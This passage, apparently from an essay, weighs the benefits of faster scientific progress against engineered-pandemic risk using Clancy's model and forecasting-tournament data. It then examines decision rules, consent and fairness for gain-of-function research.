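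Clancy published the model in 2023 and revised it in 2024. He told 80,000 Hours that he had at first thought faster progress was obviously good, but then decided it was a mistake to take this for granted.

### A year without science

The model compares a future in which science continues as usual with one in which it stops everywhere for a year and then resumes. If the pause would do more harm than good, that year of science is worth having, and Clancy assumes that a similar speed-up would be too.

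A pause would reduce people's incomes and harm their health. Clancy estimates that new technology raises incomes by 1 percent a year, and that a pause would cut that growth to 0.75 percent for one year, leaving people about 0.25 percent poorer in every later year. World life expectancy was 72.8 years in 2019 and had been rising by about a third of a year annually. Clancy attributes 56 percent of that rise to science, or about ten weeks of life for each year of research.

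Small individual gains from faster science add up across a population. Clancy (2026), in *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, considers a single year in which US growth rises from 2 to 2.1 percent and health improves 5 percent faster. Each American would get about $90 a year and 1.8 extra days of life. He values these gains at about $1.2 trillion for 340 million people over 25 years, without subtracting anything for the dangers of faster progress.

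The 2023 model subtracts the expected harm of engineered pandemics from the benefits of faster science. It assumes that around 2037 or 2038, biotechnology will allow small groups to cause mass death, raising everyone's yearly chance of dying. An extra year's worth of scientific progress brings that date a year closer. In the main version of the model, this progress doesn't affect when the danger ends, so the dangerous period lasts a year longer.

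The danger also arrives long before the benefits. Clancy estimates that a discovery takes 20 years to become a technology in rich countries and another 54 to reach the average person, whereas a pandemic would cross borders in weeks or months. He discounts later effects by 2 percent a year because the world may change so much that past trends no longer help predict it. Most of that 2 percent is the chance that AI transforms the economy. At this rate, a benefit 74 years away counts for 22 percent of its value, and a harm 15 years away counts for 74 percent.

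Clancy explains the trade-off with a parent who can delay the danger by a year. Suppose the dangerous period starts when the child is born and adds a chance *d* of dying each year. An extra year of danger threatens two lives, the child's and that of a grandchild who might never be born. The benefits come so late that only the grandchild gets them. If *x* and *y* are the proportional gains in lifetime welfare from higher income and longer life, the year of science is worth having when:

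**2*d* < *x* + *y***

In Clancy's units, a healthy year of life is worth 2, and a 0.25 percent rise in income adds about 0.0025 a year, so *x* is 0.125 percent. The ten extra weeks of life make *y* about 0.26 percent. The break-even value of *d* is half the sum of *x* and *y*, or roughly 0.2 percent a year.

Including great-grandchildren raises it to about 0.26 percent, because three lives are then at risk and two generations benefit. Counting later generations therefore strengthens the case for faster science, if its benefits last.

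### The forecasting tournament

Clancy estimated the danger using the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament brought together 169 people between June and October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, and others were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The organisers rewarded accuracy and persuasive arguments, and the two groups saw each other's reasoning before giving their final answers.

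The table shows the median forecasts for a genetically engineered pathogen. Clancy had answers from up to 89 superforecasters but only 14 biosecurity experts.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Kills more than 1% of humanity within five years | 4% | 10.25% |
| Kills more than 10% of humanity | 0.85% | 4% |
| Causes human extinction | 0.01% | 1% |

The groups' probability estimates differ by a factor of less than three for a large engineered pandemic, and by a factor of 100 for one that ends humanity.

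Clancy converted these answers into a yearly risk. He assumed that, on average, pandemics in the smallest category kill 2 percent of humanity and those killing more than a tenth without causing extinction kill 20 percent. He also assumed that the danger rises in a single step. A person's yearly chance of dying in an engineered pandemic then rises by 0.0021 percentage points using the superforecasters' figures and by 0.0385 using the experts'. Clancy compares these increases to repeating the COVID-19 deaths of 2021 every 48 years and every two and a half years, respectively.

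The conversion leaves out any pandemic that kills less than 1 percent of humanity, or about 80 million people, so its estimate of the added risk is probably too low. COVID-19, for example, would not have counted. Clancy also warns that the forecasts are only weak evidence that the danger will rise at all, because the changes over time are small compared with the disagreement among forecasters.

### Results without the loss of future generations

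Clancy measures the return on research against the good done by giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. A return of 70 means that a dollar spent on science does 70 times as much good. He puts worldwide spending on basic science at $357 billion a year.

| Added yearly risk of death | Expected deaths a year, at today's population | Return in his preferred model | Return in a simpler model |
|---|---|---|---|
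| None | 0 | 69 | 331 |
| 0.0021% (superforecasters) | 170,000 | 68 | 326 |
| 0.0385% (experts) | 3.1 million | 48 | 239 |
| 0.13% | 10.6 million | 0 | about 43 |
| 0.15% | 12.4 million | negative | 0 |

The expected benefits of faster science exceed the expected harm from engineered pandemics under both groups' forecasts. Even the experts' forecast would have to more than triple to reverse this result.

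The two models differ mostly in how they treat health. In the simpler one, a pause slightly lowers the population's growth rate forever, so much of the loss is people who are never born. The preferred model keeps births constant and assumes that health gains shrink as more people approach age 120. Switching to it cuts the return by almost 80 percent but the break-even risk by only about 15 percent, because the benefit of delaying the danger also falls.

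Clancy settles on a return of about 60. His first version gave 220, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on how he models it. The starting date of the danger matters much less. If the danger began immediately, the simpler model's return using the experts' forecasts would fall from 239 to 227.

### How extinction changes the answer

These results treat extinction as a very large number of deaths. They leave out any good that would have come after the current period, during which past trends still help us predict the future.

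Clancy measures the value of that future in years of present welfare, where one year is the total welfare of everyone alive today. In his preferred model, on the experts' forecasts, a year of science is worth about 0.022 of such a year, or eight days. The same forecasts imply that an extra year of danger adds a 0.023 percent chance of extinction. A year of science therefore does as much harm as good when the future is worth:

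0.022 ÷ 0.00023 = roughly 95 years of present welfare

If the future is worth more than that, the model favours slowing science down. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction at about 0.00016 percent a year, roughly 140 times lower, which raises the threshold to about 19,000 years. In the simpler model, the two thresholds are about 470 and 91,000 years.

The 95-year threshold is easy to meet. Most people who expect humanity to avoid disaster in the near future would expect civilisation to last more than another century. Even the experts, who were the tournament's pessimists, should expect this. They gave a 6 percent chance of extinction from any cause by 2100, and if the yearly risk implied by that forecast continued, humanity would last about 1,200 more years on average.

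The higher threshold is harder to judge. Clancy mentions Tyler Cowen's view that a population of around 10 billion will last for centuries but not for 50,000 years. At today's living standards, such a future would probably be worth less than 19,000 years of present welfare. But if people became ten times as rich, each year would count about twice as much in Clancy's units, so 10,000 years would be enough to meet the threshold.

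The discount rate can also determine whether faster science is worth the risk. Suppose the population stays constant, incomes grow by 1 percent a year, and an analyst discounts future welfare by 0.5 percent a year, the rate of pure time preference that the British review kept. The future is then worth about 400 years of present welfare. That is enough to reject faster science on the experts' forecasts, but the rate would have to be below about 0.05 percent to reject it on the superforecasters'.

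Without discounting, a civilisation with a thousand times today's population would pass the 19,000-year threshold in 19 years, so even a modest chance of such a civilisation could outweigh all the ordinary benefits of science. That conclusion requires adding up welfare across however many people exist, which many philosophers reject. It also requires confidence that a year of research today would still affect extinction in the way the model assumes.

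### Which forecasters to believe

Clancy thinks the superforecasters are more likely to be right. Part of his evidence is a test in which participants predicted one another's forecasts. Superforecasters who scored in the top fifth put the risk of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 0.4 percent, and those in the bottom fifth put it at 7 percent. Among experts, the figures were 1.1 and 32 percent. People who understand the other side's arguments may well have better judgement, but the test did not measure how well they predict pandemics.

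Clancy also suspects that the experts are generally pessimistic. The third of participants most worried about AI gave a 0.14 percent chance that a natural disaster such as an asteroid or a supervolcano would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. The least worried third gave 0.01 percent. AI doesn't make such disasters more likely, so temperament probably explains some of the gap. He argues that pessimists are more likely to become experts on catastrophe, while superforecasters learn from their mistakes. But they learn by forecasting fairly common events, which does little to help them judge whether an event has a 1 in 100 or a 1 in 10,000 chance.

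Finally, Clancy cites a 2014 project in which specialists estimated the chance that various groups would carry out biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. Their middle estimates add up to 2.75 attacks and their low estimates to 1.23, while one attack actually happened. This is weak evidence against the middle estimates, because if attacks happen independently and the true average is 2.75, there is a 24 percent chance of one or none.

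The tournament has since provided better evidence, as 38 of its 172 questions had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Participants' short-term accuracy was also almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risk. These results remove one reason to trust the superforecasters over the experts on extinction, but they give no reason to trust the experts more.

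Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6 percent. AI reached that level in July 2025. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, so the superforecasters didn't always expect too little change.

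The surprise about AI also affects Clancy's discount rate. If AI is more likely to transform the world than he assumed, and the total rate is 4 percent a year instead of 2, benefits 74 years away count for only 5 percent of their value, while a danger 15 years away still counts for 54 percent. That would make science look worse, unless AI also shortened the delay before people benefit.

### Could faster science end the danger sooner?

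Science might also protect people, for example through better vaccines or earlier detection of outbreaks. In the main model, the dangerous period has a 2 percent chance of ending each year for unrelated reasons, so it lasts 50 years on average. One extra year adds about 2 percent to the total risk of extinction. To offset this, the extra science would have to lower the risk in every dangerous year by about 2 percent. Clancy roughly estimates that it would lower the risk by 0.26 percent, the same proportion by which a year of science extends life in general.

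The case for speed is much stronger if science can end the dangerous period. Suppose that at the normal pace of progress, the world needs 30 years to get from the first dangerous technology to reliable protection. If science permanently moves 10 percent faster, the danger starts sooner but lasts only about 27 years. Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar argument about economic growth in 2020.

Clancy has some evidence that scientists would respond to the threat. NIH funding roughly follows the number of deaths each disease causes, and its infectious-disease institute grew quickly after AIDS appeared and again when the government feared bioterrorism. After May 2020, about 5 percent of new scientific papers concerned COVID-19. The tournament's biosecurity experts also made forecasts that imply the yearly chance of a large engineered pandemic will fall from 0.41 percent before 2050 to 0.13 percent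 afterwards, although nobody knows how much of that decline they attributed to science.

This argument assumes that the protection arrives in time. COVID-19 research expanded after the virus had spread, and a similar response would be useless against a first pandemic that nobody survived. The argument also assumes that civilisation reaches safety by the same general progress that creates the danger. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Toby Ord argues that the value of moving every kind of progress ahead by a year depends on whether humanity's end would also come sooner, which we know little about. His alternative is to speed up some kinds of progress relative to others. A funder who wants protection can pay for vaccines and detection without speeding up everything else.

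### Clancy's conclusion

Clancy gives the superforecasters a 75 percent chance of being right. If the experts are right instead, he sees a 50 percent chance that it is too late for a pause to help, because scientists have already made the discoveries that create the danger and other technology, such as AI, will make them usable. He also sees a 50 percent chance that faster science would reduce the risk. That leaves about a 6 percent chance (25% × 50% × 50%) that faster science isn't worth the risk of extinction.

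As Clancy acknowledges, a 94 percent chance of being right doesn't settle an expected-value question, because the losses in the other 6 percent could be far larger than the gains. He prefers not to do that calculation because he distrusts models that go so far beyond historical experience, but his own probabilities allow a rough version. If the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk gets a weight of 75 percent and the experts' estimate gets 25 percent, the average is 0.0058 percent a year, almost all of it from the experts' estimate. Faster science then does more harm than good if the future is worth more than about 480 years of present welfare, rather than 19,000. If his two 50 percent chances apply to both groups' forecasts, and science has no effect on extinction in the other cases, the threshold rises to about 1,900 years.

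Clancy recommends pursuing faster science and lower biological risk separately, much as a government can promote economic growth while also subsidising clean energy. This is sensible advice for a general science funder, because most research has little connection to pandemics, and reducing a danger directly usually sacrifices less than slowing all research. But the calculation with his own probabilities suggests that lowering biological risk deserves more weight than he gives it, at least for anyone who cares about people living a thousand years from now.

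### Applying the model to a narrow field

Clancy allows exceptions to his advice, and in a footnote he cites gain-of-function research as one area where the risks are unusually prominent. An analyst can keep the structure of his model for such an area, which compares early harms with later benefits in a single unit.

The return of about 70 doesn't apply to gain-of-function research, because it is an average for all of science. Suppose a laboratory spends a hypothetical $5 million a year on such research. In Clancy's units, a healthy year of life is worth as much as $100,000 in benchmark transfers. At the average return, a year of the laboratory's work would be worth 3,500 healthy years, or about 117 lives if each death takes away 30 healthy years. That is far more than the 20 expected deaths per laboratory-year in the corrected version of Fouchier's estimate. To offset 2,000 deaths, the bottom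 of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, the research would have to do about 17 times as much good per dollar as average science.

The argument that it may be too late to stop the danger is also much weaker for accidents. Published knowledge stays available after a pause, but a pause can still prevent accidents, because a laboratory can't release a dangerous virus it never made. The danger in Clancy's model begins years after the research, whereas an accident can happen during the experiment.

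The forecasts provide a rough check on the accident estimates, because the tournament's question covered engineered pathogens regardless of how they were released. For the years up to 2030, the superforecasters' answers imply a yearly chance of about 0.04 percent that such a pathogen kills more than 1 percent of humanity, and the experts' answers imply about 0.18 percent. Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, applied to the 14 facilities that Klotz counted, gives a 0.14 to 1.4 percent yearly chance of a pandemic from accidents alone. The top of that range fits the experts' forecast only if most of those pandemics would kill fewer than 80 million people.

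## Reasons for more caution than expected value requires

Suppose a year of research at one laboratory is certain to save 2,000 lives but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a pandemic that kills 20 million people. Refusing to fund the research would mean 2,000 certain deaths, the same as the expected death toll from a pandemic if it is funded, so expected value favors neither option. Many people would still refuse to fund it, because they think avoiding a catastrophe matters more than expected value implies.

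The gamble matches the lowest of Lipsitch and Inglesby's accident estimates. No research is certain to save lives, but assuming certainty makes it easier to see how different rules for handling risk change the answer.

### Four ways to rank the options

One way to express extra caution is to let the loss grow faster than the number of deaths. If it grows as deaths to the power 1.2, a pandemic that kills 10,000 times as many people is about 63,000 times as bad. The gamble is then about 6.3 times worse than the certain deaths:

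**(1 ÷ 10,000) × 10,000^1.2 = 10,000^0.2 = about 6.3**

The gamble is only 2.5 times worse with an exponent of 1.1 but 100 times worse with an exponent of 1.5, and there is no obvious way to choose between the two.

Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, defends a different rule, which counts every death equally but gives more weight to worse outcomes. The calculation starts from the worst outcome, 20 million deaths. It then adds the improvement if no pandemic happens, which has a probability of 0.9999. A cautious person gives that improvement less weight than its probability, for example the probability squared:

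**20 million − (0.9999² × 20 million) = about 4,000 deaths**

With the weights that squaring gives, the gamble is as bad as 4,000 certain deaths. Squaring is only an illustration, and Buchak thinks reasonable people can choose different weights.

*Maximin* is the most cautious of the four rules. Someone who uses it picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Probabilities don't affect the choice, so it would be the same even if the chance of a pandemic were 1 in a trillion.

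| Rule | Gamble is as bad as this many certain deaths | Better option |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 2,000 | Neither |
| Buchak's rule, weights squared | About 4,000 | Certain deaths |
| Loss grows as deaths to the power 1.2 | About 9,300 | Certain deaths |
| Maximin | 20 million | Certain deaths |

Real decisions rarely offer a safe option, because a natural pandemic can happen whether or not the research goes ahead. Selgelid's invented example includes this risk. Without the research, there is a 10 percent chance of a natural H5N1 pandemic that kills 100 million people. With it, there is a 50 percent chance that better control measures will cut that toll to 40 million. But the research also adds a 1.1 percent chance of a pandemic from an accident or deliberate misuse. In most of those cases the strain is no worse than a natural one, but the 1.1 percent includes a 0.1 percent chance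 of a worse strain that kills 1 billion or 2.5 billion people.

Selgelid compares the two options by expected value and maximin. The table adds the other two rules.

| Rule | Without the research | With the research | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 10 million | 9.66 million | Research |
| Buchak's rule, weights squared | 19 million | 18.6 million | Research |
| Loss grows as deaths to the power 1.2 | 14.7 million | 15.8 million | No research |
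| Maximin | 100 million | 2.5 billion | No research |

Buchak's rule still favours the research here, even though it makes the gamble in the first example look twice as bad. The research works partly like insurance, because it reduces the toll of a pandemic that might happen anyway. A rule that gives extra weight to bad outcomes also gives extra weight to improving them.

The rule discounts benefits much more heavily when they depend on luck. Buchak gives the example of a choice between law school, with a 99 percent chance of a career worth 1, and music school, with a 10 percent chance of a career worth 10. Music school has a slightly higher expected value, 1 compared with 0.99. With squared weights, music school is worth 0.1 and law school about 0.98. Similarly, a project with a 1 percent chance of saving a million people from an everyday disease would count as saving 100 lives instead of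 10,000. A cautious funder therefore needs to know whether the research would help most when things go badly or when they are already going well.

### Risk aversion over lives

Selgelid illustrates the appeal of caution with a die roll. The player loses $100,000 on a six and wins $20,001 on any other number. The expected gain is 83 cents, but almost anyone who isn't rich would be foolish to play, because the harm of losing a house is greater than the benefit of winning $20,001.

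That is a good reason to be cautious with money, but it doesn't apply to lives. A person's death is equally bad however many others die. Yet raising the death toll to the power of 1.2 makes the last death in a pandemic that kills 20 million count about six times as much as the last death in an accident that kills 2,000.

The objection is stronger from the point of view of the people at risk. If the victims could be any of 8 billion people, each person has a 1 in 4 million chance of dying under either option. Someone who uses the power of 1.2 would accept up to 9,300 certain deaths to avoid the gamble, but that many deaths would raise everyone's risk to about 1 in 860,000. People who cared only about their own survival would all prefer the gamble.

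*Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* raises a similar objection to Buchak's theory, which gives more weight to the interests of people who are worse off. When outcomes are uncertain, her argument for the theory can lead to choices that go against every rational individual's preferences.

Defenders of caution can reply that people care about more than their own survival. A pandemic that kills 20 million might overwhelm hospitals, wreck economies and leave survivors without their families, while 2,000 scattered deaths would not. This is a strong point, but the analyst can count those harms directly. If they are as bad as another 20 million deaths, the gamble has an expected loss equivalent to 4,000 deaths, and no special attitude to risk is necessary. Adding risk aversion to account for the same harms would count them twice.

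In *A Small Chance of Disaster*, Broome (2013) concludes that people should maximise the expected amount of good, without extra risk aversion. He admits that the case for expected utility theory, the wider framework behind this view, is open to dispute, but thinks the theory is closer to the truth than the alternatives.

Buchak has a separate argument for caution when a decision affects other people. If we don't know how much risk someone would accept, she argues, we should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. We should take a risk on their behalf only if every reasonable person would take it. A government can't know the attitudes of everyone a pandemic might reach, so this principle would favour the more cautious weights.

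The principle is attractive when one person takes a risk for another, as a trustee does with someone's savings. It is less convincing in the two-option example, where each person's chance of dying is the same under both options, so even a very cautious person who cared only about that chance could be indifferent between them. The principle supports avoiding the gamble only if people also mind how many others would die with them.

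Buchak also explains why attitudes to risk matter more for a single gamble than for a series. Someone might prefer a certain $4 to a coin flip for $10 or nothing. But over thousands of flips the gamble is almost sure to average about $5 per flip, so even a cautious person should choose it. Accident risks don't average out like this on any useful timescale. If the 14 facilities that Klotz counted each had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a pandemic, the average wait for one would be about 700 years.

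The risk of natural pandemics also affects the result. Suppose there is already a 30 percent chance that one will kill 20 million people over the period in question, and that at most one pandemic happens. With squared weights, the added laboratory risk then counts as about 2,800 deaths instead of 4,000. If the natural risk is above 50 percent, the gamble becomes the better option, because avoiding a pandemic is now the less likely outcome and the rule gives it less weight. That seems a strange reason to accept a laboratory risk. The result also depends on how long a period the analyst considers.

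For small risks of disaster, squared weights raise the estimated loss by at most a factor of two. Published accident estimates differ by far more than even a factor of six, so risk aversion will usually change the decision only when the research's expected harms and benefits were already nearly equal.

### Not knowing the probabilities

*Ambiguity aversion* is a dislike of not knowing the odds, whereas risk aversion can apply even when the odds are known. In a thought experiment that the economist Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, one urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Most people would rather bet on the first urn, even if they can choose the colour and have no reason to think either colour is more common in the second.

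In the laboratory example, suppose the chance of a pandemic is either 1 in 20,000 or 3 in 20,000, and the two seem equally likely. The expected toll is then either 1,000 or 3,000 deaths, with an average of 2,000. Someone who judges by the worst plausible probability would use the figure of 3,000 expected deaths and reject the gamble.

This kind of caution can lead to more deaths. Suppose an agency faces 100 such gambles and accepts 2,500 certain deaths to avoid each one. It accepts 250,000 deaths in total, whereas the gambles would have caused 200,000 on average. If the agency applies the same pessimism to the benefits, it may also reject useful research only because nobody has studied its effects closely.

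A better reason to lean towards the pessimistic estimates is that the optimistic ones may be biased. The Blog of the APA's *The Increasing Global Biosecurity Threat* (2025) argues that society mostly leaves these decisions to the researchers, whose careers and livelihoods can depend on the work. If researchers tend to underestimate their own laboratories' risks, an analyst should raise their figures. This adjustment and an allowance for errors in the argument behind an estimate both correct the probability itself, so they belong in an ordinary expected-value calculation. A further penalty for ambiguity would need its own justification, and people's preferences about urns provide little.

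### The value of waiting

A laboratory can usually run a postponed experiment later, but nobody can undo a pandemic. Waiting can therefore be worthwhile if it gives people time to learn more about the risk.

Suppose an experiment would save 3,000 lives, and its accident risk has an 80 percent chance of amounting to 500 expected deaths and a 20 percent chance of amounting to 10,000. The average is 2,400 deaths, so starting now would save an expected 600 lives on balance. Now suppose two years of collecting accident data would reveal which figure is right, but the delay would reduce the benefit by 300 lives.

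- If the risk is low, the experiment goes ahead and saves 2,700 − 500 = 2,200 lives on balance.
- If the risk is high, the government cancels it, and the net result is zero.
- The expected gain from waiting is 80% × 2,200 = 1,760 lives.

Waiting is better than starting now by 1,160 lives, even though starting now passes an expected-value test. (All of these numbers are invented.) This result doesn't depend on risk aversion. The first test left out the option of waiting, and an expected-value calculation that includes it gives the right answer.

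The delay has to produce information that could change the decision. If the accident data never arrived, the government would face the same choice two years later with 300 fewer lives to save. The 2014 funding pause produced the Gryphon assessment, but not the accident data that Gryphon needed to estimate absolute risk. A pause that included mandatory accident reporting would have been better justified.

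Delay can also cause irreversible harm, because a natural pandemic could arrive during the wait and kill people whom the research might have saved. In this example, waiting is still the better choice if the delay results in fewer than 1,750 deaths.

### When the worst cases dominate

The economist Martin Weitzman developed a more radical argument for caution in the context of climate change. He argued that scientific uncertainty leaves a heavy tail of possible disasters. If welfare losses grow quickly enough along that tail, the expected loss has no upper limit. A cost-benefit analysis would then justify paying almost any price to reduce the risk, however unlikely the disaster.

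According to *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, some critics say Weitzman's result may be irrelevant to practical cost-benefit analysis, some doubt that the tail is so heavy, and others question his assumption about how welfare falls in a disaster. Broome replies that there must be a limit to how bad anything on Earth can be, because humans are a finite species on a finite planet.

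The worst cases can still account for most of a finite total. With the tail that Cirillo and Taleb estimated from past epidemics, disasters that kill between 800 million and 8 billion people would account for about 60 percent of expected deaths. If the loss is proportional to deaths raised to the power 1.2, these disasters would account for about 75 percent of the expected loss. Risk aversion therefore makes the answer depend even more on events that nobody has observed.

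Broome writes that climate change will probably kill tens of millions of people, and that there might be a 1 in 100 chance that it kills billions. The expected deaths from the catastrophe are also in the tens of millions, so the catastrophe doesn't dominate the calculation. If it matters far more than the likely deaths, it must be because extinction would prevent trillions of future people from existing. Many people find that prospect terrible, yet also think that adding people to the world is neither good nor bad in itself. They have to explain why extinction would be so much worse than the deaths it involves.

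The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a narrower use of maximin in 2006. Building on work by John Rawls, he argued that judging options by their worst outcomes makes sense under three conditions:

- the decision-makers have no reliable probabilities;
- they care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options have outcomes that they could not accept.

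He added that the threats must be realistic, so that a merely imaginable disaster can't block every decision.

Gain-of-function research only partly meets the first condition. Published estimates differ enormously, but accident records and models still give some reason to think a risk of 1 in 100,000 is more plausible than 1 in 33 billion. The second condition fails if the research is the only way to prevent many pandemic deaths, because saving those people is not a minor gain. This condition is easier to meet when safer research would provide nearly the same benefits.

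The third condition requires the cautious option to guarantee an acceptable minimum, which is difficult when a natural pandemic could also kill tens of millions. Maximin gives no reason to prefer either option if both have the same worst outcome. Selgelid avoids this problem in his example by assuming that the laboratory strain could be far worse than anything nature would produce. Maximin is therefore most plausible when an experiment would create a threat worse than any natural one and has a good, safer substitute. But an expected-value comparison would probably also favor the substitute in that case.

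Even then, Selgelid objects that maximin ignores how much people would give up and how small the difference between the worst outcomes might be. If the worst outcome were 100 million deaths without the research and 100,001,000 with it, maximin would rule out the research even if it were almost certain to save millions.

### Precaution against both choices

The *precautionary principle* is a family of rules for acting on serious threats before the science is certain. A weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment holds that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". Few people object to this version. An analyst who multiplies uncertain harms by their probabilities already follows it, and the words "cost-effective" allow the analyst to weigh a precaution's benefits against its cost.

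Under a strong version of the precautionary principle, people should not do anything that might cause serious harm. Sunstein argues that this is incoherent, because doing nothing might cause serious harm too. His example is genetically modified crops, which might damage the environment but might also prevent a famine. Selgelid applies the point to gain-of-function research. The principle forbids the research because an accident could start a pandemic, but it also forbids stopping it because a natural pandemic could kill people whom the findings might have saved.

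Sunstein suggests that people miss the contradiction because some dangers come to mind more easily than others. A laboratory escape is easier to picture than a vaccine that arrives a month late because somebody cancelled an experiment.

The other cautious rules have the same problem. Suppose the research raises the chance of a laboratory pandemic that kills 20 million people by 1 in 10,000, and lowers the chance of an equally deadly natural one by the same amount. The overall chance of losing 20 million people stays the same, so all four rules rank doing the research and not doing it equally, however averse to catastrophe the government is. Caution is a reason to oppose the research only if the research makes catastrophes more likely or more severe on balance, and defenders deny that it does.

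Sunstein's own version applies only to catastrophes whose likelihood exceeds some threshold. The threshold would stop remote possibilities from blocking everything, but someone has to choose it. If it were 1 in a million per project, 200 projects with a risk of 1 in 2 million each would all fall below it, although together they carry a 1 in 10,000 risk. The philosopher Steve Clarke adds that even a moderate rule yields contradictory advice if the risks of doing the research and of refusing it both exceed the threshold.

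Clarke also argues that the principle is redundant if it only reminds people to consider plausible, serious risks, because cost-benefit analysis already does so, and that it can ignore the benefits people give up if it replaces that analysis. Buchak offers her rule as an alternative because it counts every outcome, including the losses from precaution, while giving more weight to the worst ones.

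Precaution can also harm security. Giordano and DiEuliis (2025), in *Dual use and gain-of-function research*, point out that American restrictions don't bind other countries, and warn that the restrictions may give rivals an opening to pursue the work for harmful purposes. This risk counts against precaution only if the restrictions lead to work abroad that would not have happened otherwise.

Some forms of caution also give tiny probabilities more influence. A 1 in a million chance of 2 billion deaths has the same expected toll as the original gamble. But if the loss is the number of deaths raised to the power of 1.2, this chance is about 16 times worse than 2,000 certain deaths, compared with 6.3 times for the original gamble. With Buchak's squared weights, it is still only twice as bad. Anyone who worries that expected value gives too much influence to improbable disasters should therefore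 be wary of a loss that grows faster than the number of deaths.

### Risks that people did not accept

All of these rules rank options by how good or bad their outcomes are. A different objection is that researchers have no right to endanger people who never agreed to the risk, even if the research would save more people than it killed.

The Nuremberg Code, which judges wrote in 1947 after the trial of Nazi doctors, allows an experiment on people only if it would produce valuable results that no other method could provide and its risks are in proportion to its humanitarian importance. *The ethics of biosafety considerations in gain-of-function research* (Evans, Lipsitch and Levinson, 2015) argues that these two requirements should also cover experiments that endanger the public, even when they have no human subjects. Until then, research ethics had mostly treated laboratory infections as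 a workplace health issue.

The gap in protection between research participants and bystanders is hard to defend. *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* reports that US rules set no specific limit on the risks a study can impose on people outside it, and do not require their consent. It cites the bioethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch, who finds this hard to reconcile with the idea that participants and bystanders matter equally. If anything, bystanders have the stronger complaint, because volunteers can read about the risks and refuse.

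The two Nuremberg requirements add little to a well-designed expected-value test, which already compares the research with safer alternatives and checks that the extra benefit exceeds the extra risk. The Code's first principle, voluntary consent, would change the answer far more. But nobody can ask 8 billion people for permission, and a single refusal would block the research.

A strict consent rule would also forbid many ordinary activities. Selgelid describes an argument by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who notes that people impose risks on their neighbours whenever they drive down the street. Hansson argues that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that others may override it if the exposure is part of a fair system that benefits each person at risk. For example, drivers endanger pedestrians, but most pedestrians also benefit from ambulances and delivery vans.

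The bystanders' complaint can also carry limited weight. Suppose causing a death counts as twice as bad as failing to prevent one. In the two-option example, the research would then have to save 4,000 lives instead of 2,000. This resembles the result of Buchak's rule, but the extra weight does not depend on uncertainty and would apply even if the accident were certain. Someone who accepted both reasons for caution would require about 8,000 lives saved.

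Private laboratories may have a stronger duty to avoid causing harm than to prevent it. The distinction is less clear for governments, which also have a duty to protect their citizens from natural pandemics. A health ministry that let people die to avoid any risk of causing deaths would have to justify that choice. Still, a government that gave exactly equal weight to deaths it causes and deaths it fails to prevent would have to accept research that killed 2,000 unwilling people to save 2,001 others, and few people would accept that.

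The doctrine of double effect can allow an action that causes harm if the harm is neither the aim nor the means of achieving it, and if the good outweighs the harm. A laboratory accident meets the first condition, because it is neither the purpose of the research nor the way the research produces benefits. The second condition still requires comparing the good with the harm, which is the original problem. The philosopher Suzanne Uniacke, writing about deliberate misuse, draws a more practical lesson from the doctrine, which is that scientists share responsibility for harms they foresee and make possible, and so must reduce the risks.

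In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A Framework for Tomorrow's Pathogen Research* (2024), a task force of researchers holds that the promise of knowledge alone can't justify risking other people's lives, and that research with pandemic risks should have a high probability of benefiting public health. This standard is stricter than expected value, since a 1 percent chance of saving a million people would fail it despite an expected benefit of 10,000 lives. It makes sense if bystanders deserve a benefit they are likely to receive, but it would also exclude some research that most of them might want.

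### Who bears the risk and who benefits

Some people would bear much of the risk and receive little of the benefit. The Bulletin task force notes that wealthier countries, and wealthier people within them, have often gained earlier and more from medical research, while pandemics have often done the most harm to already disadvantaged people. Researchers and journals receive grants and prestige even if the work never benefits public health. The doctors and health officials who would handle an outbreak gain nothing directly, and reviewers seldom consult them.

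An expected-value test can hide an unequal distribution of benefits and harms. Suppose a project would save 3,000 lives and cause 2,000 deaths on average. Rich countries, which have 16 percent of the world's population, receive 80 percent of the benefit, while the deaths are spread across the world in proportion to population.

| | Lives saved | Deaths caused | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich countries | 2,400 | 320 | 2,080 saved |
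| Rest of the world | 600 | 1,680 | 1,080 lost |
| Total | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 saved |

The project passes an expected-value test but makes most of humanity less safe, so it fails Hansson's condition, at least if the project itself is the system that must benefit everyone. The condition is much easier to meet if the system is science as a whole, because vaccines and antibiotics have helped people almost everywhere. But then the benefits of safe research could be used to justify any dangerous project. Judging the particular kind of research seems fairer, since a government can stop it without giving up the rest of science.

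Selgelid thinks Hansson's rule is too strict, because a small unfairness might be acceptable if the gains are very large, and no project will spread its benefits perfectly evenly. He would instead treat a risk as more acceptable the more fairly the system works. Buchak (2026) also connects caution with fairness, arguing in a conference talk that taking a risk for another person is closely related to dividing benefits and burdens between people.

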